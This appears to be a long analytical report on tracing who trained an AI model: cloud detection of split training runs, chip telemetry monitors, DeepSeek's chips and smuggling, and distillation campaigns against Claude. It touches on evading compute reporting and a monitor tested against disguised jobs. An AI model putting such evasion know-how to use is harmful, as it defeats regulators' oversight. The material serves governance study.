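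Reinforcement learning may be easier to divide, because each site can work largely on its own while the model attempts a task, so the chips need to exchange updates less often. Erdil cautions that researchers do not understand this kind of training as well. It also tends to use chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume in their main estimate that reinforcement learning achieves only 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, so the same number of operations would take at least twice as many chip-days as in the worked example. Developers may therefore have more choice about where to put their chips but need more of them.

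### Runs split among cloud accounts

A developer who rents chips has less to build, but the cloud company can see much more than a satellite can. It knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how quickly they exchange data, and who pays. Seferis and Fist ask whether providers could use such records to detect "compute structuring", in which a developer divides or disguises a run to stay below a reporting threshold. The name comes from the money-laundering practice of splitting a large payment into small ones that banks do not have to report.

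In their proposed system, the provider first marks a job as possible training if its total operations, its speed, or the traffic between its machines is high enough. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest examining jobs from 10^24 upwards, to catch training that a customer has split into smaller jobs. The system then adds up marked jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange enough data. If the total is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

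Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is likely feasible, including for existing forms of distributed training, because a frontier run would still produce a great deal of traffic even with 1,000 times less communication. They reasoned through possible cases and did not test the system on real cloud customers. Detection would fail if developers learned to train the parts almost independently. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can support a frontier run, and that these providers verify their customers and share reports with each other or a regulator. Sharing reports would need new rules and cooperation between rival countries.

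The system both contributes to attribution and depends on it. To add up two jobs from different accounts, providers must know that the same developer is behind both, or notice that the jobs are exchanging data. A verified name may belong to an intermediary, but the provider still starts with a contract, a payment and a record of activity, which is far more than Epoch AI had at Horinger.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed threshold. The latecomer's run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP is far below both the 10^26 threshold and Anthropic's suggested 10^25. After another year of sixfold gains, the same run would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and its total operations would not attract attention even at the 10^24 level. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the thresholds regularly, but lower thresholds would catch many more ordinary customers, and an inspector might have to clear each one.

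### Recognising training from inside the chip

Chips also produce telemetry, which is data about their own operation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether this data can distinguish training from other work. The monitor used only signals that reflect the physical effects of computation. It had no access to a model's weights, its training data or the settings its developer chose, so a company could submit to monitoring without revealing its main secrets.

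In June 2026, researchers reported results for a monitor that classifies computing jobs as training or not training, using nine types of Nvidia chip across four generations. Over five rounds, they alternated between improving the monitor and looking for ways to defeat it, covering 20 families of evasion strategy. The final monitor classified 98.2% of all the jobs correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult kinds of unexpected jobs, including deliberately disguised ones.

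The lower range is more relevant when a developer is trying to hide. Even 98.2% accuracy could produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are training, and the monitor misclassifies 1.8% of training jobs and 1.8% of other jobs. It would correctly flag about 20 jobs and wrongly flag about 18 others. An inspector could reasonably treat such an alarm as grounds for a closer look, but not as proof of a violation.

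Telemetry could still show whether the machines inside a known building are training a model or serving one, which satellite images of Horinger did not reveal. It cannot help find a secret building, because the monitor needs access to the chips. A government or cloud company with that access will usually already know who operates the hardware, though not necessarily who has rented it.

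## DeepSeek and the dispute over which chips trained its models

The dispute over DeepSeek's models is about which chips trained them, where those chips were, and whether the company was allowed to have them. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, made the models, because it puts its name on them and publishes their weights. If frontier training is as conspicuous as commonly claimed, outsiders should be able to answer these questions about chips for a famous company they already watch.

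### R1 and its 2,048 chips

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. According to Quartz (2026), the company disclosed that it had built R1 for under $6 million on lower-capacity Nvidia hardware. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single day that month, according to the newsletter writer Linas.

Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it based R1, on 2,048 H800s. The price is consistent with that chip count if the price covers only a final training run. Renting 2,048 chips for 60 days would cost $5.9 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The price can hardly include staff, earlier experiments or buying the chips, which would cost $20 million even at $10,000 each. It is far too low to be the total spending of a company trying to compete with OpenAI.

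DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the United States restricted exports of better ones in October 2022, and Washington did not restrict the H800 until a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them in that time. The 2,048 used to train V3 would be less than 2% of those.

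Tom's Hardware mentions several investigations into whether DeepSeek also acquired restricted Nvidia hardware through intermediaries in Singapore. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that his letter quoted Nvidia's own description of how DeepSeek had adapted R1 to the H800. The letter is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, as it originally disclosed, but not that it used only 2,048 of them or had no better chips.

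### What surprised Washington

In AI Frontiers, Arnold uses R1 to argue that chips and data centers are poor guides to a rival's progress. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication took their surprise as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not given proper warning.

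Observers could have failed to see DeepSeek's hardware, or they could have known about it and underestimated what DeepSeek would do with it.

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 2,048 H800s would draw about 2.7 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellite searches start to become reliable, so an analyst could easily have missed the building. But the American government had another way to learn about the chips, because an American company had designed them for the Chinese market and, if Moolenaar is right, was helping DeepSeek use them. The more likely mistake was therefore to underestimate what a skilled team could do with a modest number of legal chips. Arnold makes a similar point.

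This conclusion could change. Public surprise is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies knew, since officials may not have read the warnings or may prefer not to mention them. If DeepSeek also had a large stock of restricted chips, observers missed hardware too, though neither mistake was about who the owner was. Arnold acknowledges that Chinese companies' open models give outsiders some transparency, and much of what the public knows about R1's hardware comes from DeepSeek itself.

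### An unnamed official and a region of China

The next dispute was about Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that the United States bans companies from selling to China. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After server equipment developers inspected the installations, the equipment was reportedly taken apart and shipped to China.

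In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the United States believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official also thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already alleged.

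The official declined to say how the government knew this and did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, according to the story carried by Deccan Herald. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues" but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

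The December report described a smuggling route without saying where in China the chips went, while the official named a region but no route. The accounts are compatible but may not be independent, because The Information's sources could have been officials, or the government could have relied on the same people who spoke to the reporters. Commentators soon treated the smuggling as settled. In the version of the Reuters story published by Arab News, Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, referred to Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells" but offered no new evidence that DeepSeek had them.

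Inner Mongolia is also a vague location. The region is larger than France and Spain combined, and it contains Horinger, Ulanqab and many other data centers. A satellite analyst would need to know at least the town to begin a useful search.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

The official expected the model within about a week. DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, two months later, on 24 April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains the model's design at length. Its account of the main training stage gives the amount of text, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not which chips DeepSeek used, how many, or for how long.

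Journalists filled this gap with contradictory answers. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concluded that DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips, but assumed that these were from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. It also suggested that DeepSeek hurt itself by trying to prove the worth of Chinese chips while other Chinese laboratories used smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It cited the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose sources blamed V4's delay partly on moving the training software from Nvidia to Huawei, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025.

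The technical report says that DeepSeek tested one method of speeding up communication between chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the speed gains it reports are for running models and for the trial-and-error part of reinforcement learning. Another passage explains how DeepSeek made its calculations exactly repeatable during the backward pass, the training step that calculates how to correct the weights. It refers to "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, the processing units inside Nvidia's chips. A developer that had moved all its training to Huawei chips would have little reason to write this way, so DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for at least some of the training. The passage does not show whether they were Hoppers or Blackwells.

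DeepSeek's use of 4-bit numbers for part of V4's weights is more suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the model was trained on Blackwells. Blackwells can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, while Hoppers cannot. Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, and a Chinese technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk interpreted the choice as preparation for Chinese chips. A developer can also train on one chip and convert the weights for another.

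The size of the run does not settle the matter either. V4-Pro, the larger version, uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

On H800s running at 15–35% of their peak speed, this would take about 320,000 to 760,000 chip-days, so 5,000 H800s could finish in two to five months. DeepSeek would have needed more chips for experiments and later stages of training, but it could have completed the main run without any Blackwells. The run would also fit in a fairly inconspicuous building. At the 40% efficiency assumed in earlier examples, about 3,200 H100-equivalents could do the work in three months, drawing roughly 4 MW.

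The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove signs of Blackwells makes the claim hard to test. Traces of the chips in the release would have supported the accusation, but an accuser can explain their absence by saying that DeepSeek removed them. A company that never had Blackwells could have published the same report. DeepSeek does not seem to have tried very hard to hide its use of American chips in general, since the report discusses Nvidia hardware openly.

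### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

More evidence appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a private investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread on Chinese social media. The meeting took place in May and lasted three hours and 44 minutes.

The transcript is probably genuine, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, reports that an institution involved in investing in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. Linas used an English version that somebody made from the audio and compared with the Chinese text. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also suspended its next fundraising round after the leak, which would be an odd response to a forgery. But the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising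 philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) said in July that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) repeated this in October.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters. If that is true, DeepSeek did not depend on rented foreign data centers, at least for its main work. His statement is consistent with the official's claim about a DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia, but it would be equally consistent with a site full of legal chips. Liang also said that a lack of computing power was the main difference between China and the United States. He estimated that DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips to train a model as large as the biggest in the world. This estimate does not show that DeepSeek had any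 GB300s.

Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports from the transcript that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Blackwell-series chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users and do much of the work that follows the main training stage. He finds no proof that DeepSeek ran the main stage on Huawei chips, and thinks it still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

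Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, which cites two people. This also suggests that DeepSeek had not trained V4 mainly on Huawei chips, because it was still waiting for its first deliveries. DeepSeek most likely used Nvidia chips for most of the main run and Huawei chips for some of the later work. Nothing public shows whether the Nvidia chips included Blackwells.

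### How a chip loses its buyer

Purchase records can identify an AI developer more directly than satellite images can. When a company orders thousands of chips, Nvidia or a server manufacturer records the customer, delivery address and payment. The company may also need technical help and replacement parts, which can create more records. Investigators who obtain the purchase records can establish who owns the hardware before anyone switches it on.

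An intermediary breaks this link by becoming the buyer. In the scheme that The Information described, the chips went to a permitted country and inspectors saw them there, so every record could be accurate when it was made. The records became misleading only when the smugglers moved the equipment. A single inspection cannot detect this, but inspectors who returned a few months later would find an empty hall. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a smuggled cluster, so the company would also lose that source of later information.

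When a developer rents chips, they stay at their recorded location. A Chinese developer can use a data center in Malaysia, for example, without importing any chips. The cloud company legally owns them, and the developer's name may appear only in that company's customer files. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves firms based in China, and none would answer.

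ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China obtains by each route:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |

The estimate for legal purchases has the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show sales to China. The ranges for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations in which the analyst chose the likely values of each input, so they partly reflect judgment, and they may still be too narrow.

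ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A commenter objected that this delay should not prevent training, and seems to be right. The chips constantly exchange updates with each other inside the foreign data center, so the developer in China only has to send instructions and retrieve the results. Rules on exporting Chinese users' data may be a greater obstacle, as the commenter suggests.

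A single smuggling case can change these estimates. American authorities accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. After that news, ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the alleged plot would have involved about 65,000 chips, some 20 times what V4's main run needed for three months. Smuggling on that scale could have supplied a company like DeepSeek many times over, but the case doesn't link the chips to DeepSeek.

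### Enforcement against the intermediaries

The clearest official action so far concerns the Singapore company Megaspeed. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added it to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars it from buying American semiconductors, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarises the rule and the investigation behind it. The rule also lists six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several with Megaspeed in their names, but DeepSeek is not among the seven.

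The investigation began in 2024, after the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring semiconductor sales. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of anything it had sold to Megaspeed directly or indirectly. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case.

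After about two years, the government had access to the seller's invoices, premises and chief executive, but in the rule it cites only a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It does not say that any chips reached China, or who received them. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the listed companies is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. The government may have stronger evidence that it is saving for a trial, but the case does not suggest that investigators can quickly identify the final user from business records.

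Megaspeed may also be only part of the supply chain. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief, refers to a $7.5 billion gap in the chips' trail that points to other intermediaries. It also discusses a rule on remote access to chips that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, which should make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

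### A named owner without published proof

The February accusation gave unusually complete answers to the first three of the four questions. If the official was right, the American government had noticed the run before the model came out, recognised that the chips were training a model rather than serving customers, and knew whose run it was. Satellite images of Horinger could show only that Huawei had a working AI data center, so the government presumably had a human source, intercepted messages or supply-chain records.

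The accusation against DeepSeek came with no published evidence that an outsider could check, which makes it weaker than most official statements about hacking. The FBI and Germany's foreign ministry also kept most of their evidence about the hacks of Bybit and German air traffic control secret, but they made their accusations in their own names, while the official who accused DeepSeek was anonymous.

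DeepSeek could therefore still plausibly deny using Blackwells, and its silence has done it little harm. It has never wanted to deny training V4, and could not do so plausibly, so a government worried about V4's abilities already knows whom to contact, whichever chips DeepSeek used. To punish an export violation, however, a government has to show where particular chips went.

Former employees could probably help identify the chips. ChinaTalk cites a Chinese report that DeepSeek has lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the driving-software company DeepRoute.ai. Some of them must know which machines ran their experiments.

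## Anthropic's tracing of distillation campaigns to three laboratories

A developer that distils a competitor's model usually has to send requests to the competitor's computers, which record them. Investigators therefore have much the same evidence as in a hacking case, and they don't need satellite images or chip invoices.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers in order to improve their own models. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

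The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily make, so most of the accounts may not have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### What pointed to each laboratory

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, such as when a request was sent and by what software. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

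DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggests a single operator but doesn't show who it was. Some requests asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked for politically safe ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, which any developer in China might need. Anthropic wrote that the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it did not name them.

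Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. The accounts were of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not explain the match, but a work email address or a username left in a file path would be enough. Similar mistakes exposed members of APT1.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic identified it from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also want the newest model, so this switch is weak evidence. The timing is better evidence because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before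 MiniMax released the model it was training, and so could not have selected the traffic afterwards to match the release.

### Resellers and mixed traffic

Laboratories that cannot buy access to Claude directly can buy it from proxy services. These resellers open many accounts with Anthropic and with the cloud platforms that offer Claude, then spread their customers' requests across these accounts. If Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with those of unrelated customers.

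The account and payment details then belong to the reseller, and often the internet address does too. To identify the laboratory, an investigator has to rely on whatever passes through the reseller unchanged, such as the wording of the prompts, their timing and perhaps some metadata. This makes it easier to show that a laboratory was one of the customers than to measure how much of the traffic was its own. If, for example, metadata linked 1,000 of a network's five million requests to a Moonshot employee, the employee's involvement would be fairly clear, but Anthropic would have to judge which of the other requests were Moonshot's by how closely they resembled those 1,000. Anthropic's published totals depend on this kind of sorting, and it gave no margin of error for them.

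### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains only an approximation of one prompt and no logs, addresses or account records. Mandiant published far more in 2013, including counts of logins and the operators' keyboard settings. Anthropic may have left out such details to protect its methods, as governments do, and its customers' data, but their absence makes it easier for the accused laboratories to deny the charge.

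Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and supports American export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed, when much of that progress comes from American models. It added that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. By this reasoning, both slow and fast Chinese progress support export controls. The policy conclusion therefore warrants more caution than the claim about accounts, which was somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic to make because thousands of fake customers had got past its checks.

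OpenAI provided some corroboration in the same month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. OpenAI is a competitor too, but it presumably worked from its own records.

Even perfect logs would show only that somebody collected the answers, not how much the answers improved any model. The repetition and the requests for written-out reasoning make training the most likely purpose. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 750 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 33 trillion on which it trained V4. A small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, so the campaign could still have been significant, but it could hardly have replaced the main training run.

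### Kimi K3 and the 15 days

In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the week before. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

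Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI companies had made their progress independently.

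Xian's argument counts against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, because fifteen days is far too short for the main training stage of a model that size. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot added Fable's answers near the end of training, in a stage that may take only days. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models for months beforehand. Chow notes that AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates left enough time.

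K3's writing provides some evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 laboratories, then asked frontier models to name the laboratory behind each text. The best two correctly attributed 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no more than 35% of those from the other eight. They usually mistook K3's writing for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Anyone can repeat the test on K3 because its weights are public.

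K3 may instead have picked up Claude's style from the large amount of Claude's writing on the open web, or the models acting as judges may classify an unfamiliar style as the closest familiar one. The judges also tended to attribute Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to OpenAI, which fits poorly with Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba. And a resemblance to Claude does not show that Moonshot used Fable specifically.

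### Seven laboratories by September

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares the number of exchanges in Anthropic's two reports. All the figures are minimums.

| Laboratory | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
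| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in about four hours. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, as may some of the rise in Mandiant's count of victims.

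Some campaigns were much easier to notice than others. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, more than any ordinary user would make. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

Those Moonshot requests had come from the company's own customers. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had silently forwarded them to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected users. Forwarding can lead investigators to blame the wrong party. One customer, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about an individual, believing that Kimi would analyse it. An investigator who looked only at the contents of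 that request could have wrongly concluded that the Chinese army was evading Anthropic's restrictions.

The resale market further complicated attribution. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so tracing an account to one laboratory did not establish whose traffic it carried. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a laboratory can do without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. Because the service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect training data. This is a reasonable guess, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere.

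The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) made similar accusations in the same month, this time in their own names. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. It called distillation the core of these companies' development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

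The agencies' account also has problems. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but neither was available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The agencies also repeat the claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving a model as advanced as Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. Anthropic found that the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, a less advanced model. The agencies may have seen evidence that Anthropic did not publish, but Anthropic, which has the logs, has not publicly backed the claim about Moonshot and Fable, the government's most prominent one.

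China's Commerce Ministry said the American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Some support for the accusations has come from outside the companies and governments making them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an unnamed source attributed the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model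 partly to better safeguards against distillation. In The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, people with direct knowledge said Chinese developers were turning to Gemini because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to distil. These accounts make it likely that distillation is widespread, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures for any one laboratory.

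Naming the laboratories has not led to quick punishment. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The firms included the memory-chip maker CXMT, so distillation cannot have been the reason for every proposed listing.

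### Where the logs stop

A provider's logs cover the collection of answers, but the training can happen far away. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and about four bytes per token, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take up about 260 gigabytes, which an employee could carry on a portable drive to any data center in the world. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which chips MiniMax trained on, or in which country.

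There may be exceptions when a laboratory also uses the model it is distilling as an engineering assistant. Anthropic reported that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. Such sessions could reveal machine names, chip type and the size of a run, which satellite images cannot. Anthropic has not published any such details.

A developer can avoid the provider by distilling an open-weight model on its own machines. The NSA, CISA and FBI list OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but they don't explain how they knew. Moonshot may have used a copy hosted by an American company, or the agencies may have had an informant or intercepted messages. If Moonshot had downloaded the weights and run them itself, OpenAI would have had no account to ban or requests to trace. Outsiders would have had to rely on the style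 of the finished model and whatever Moonshot's staff disclosed.

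## Hunter Alpha and Composer 2, two models released without their origin

Few companies can afford to train a model with a trillion weights, so outsiders might be expected to work out quickly who made one. Two releases in March 2026 test this idea. On 11 March, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to dozens of companies' models. On 19 March, the American company Cursor, which sells a programming tool, released Composer 2 under its own name without mentioning that it had started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

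Attributing a finished model can mean naming its ancestor, its maker or its distributor. The ancestor is the existing model whose weights the developer started from. The maker is whoever did the latest substantial training, and the distributor is whoever gives users access to the model. The public knew Hunter Alpha's distributor but not its maker, and Composer 2's maker but not its ancestor.

### Why people guessed DeepSeek

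OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) lists the model at one trillion parameters, with a context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) of about a million tokens. Chinese media had reported similar figures for DeepSeek's V4, which was then unreleased and expected as early as April. Many developers suspected that DeepSeek was testing V4 anonymously, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*.

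When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it said that it was a Chinese model and that its training data ran to May 2025, the same cutoff DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Asked who had made it, it said it knew only its name, size and context length. The developer had presumably put those details in the system prompt, so the trillion-parameter figure was the developer's claim rather than an outside measurement.

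Two engineers gave Reuters further reasons. Nabil Haouam found it unusual that a reasoning model with such a long context was free, since most comparable models are expensive to use. That suggests a developer with money to spare, which could be DeepSeek or one of its larger competitors. Daniel Dewhurst thought the model's reasoning style was probably the strongest signal, because such a style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a developer trained the model. But V4 was not available, so people could compare the style only with that of DeepSeek's older models. Styles also spread between laboratories when researchers change jobs or when several developers distil the same competitor's model.

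Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, concluded instead that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and showed different architectural patterns. DeepSeek could have changed both for a new model, so his evidence wasn't conclusive either. He turned out to be right, but he hadn't suggested who else might have developed the model.

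Several matching traits were not enough to identify who built the model. Suppose ten Chinese laboratories could have built it, and that the context length, cutoff date and reasoning style would each fit half of them by chance. DeepSeek fits all three. On average, about one of the other nine would too (9 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 1.1), and more than one if the traits tend to occur together. Developers had been waiting months for DeepSeek's V4, so they had an obvious candidate and little reason to look for others.

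### Xiaomi's announcement

On 18 March, Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of its new model, MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard reports that the team's leader, Luo Fuli, previously worked on R1 as a DeepSeek researcher. That may partly explain why the two companies' models seemed to reason alike, though nobody has shown that it does. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, its context length matched the rumours but its size did not. According to Hugging Face's article on *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller one 284 billion.

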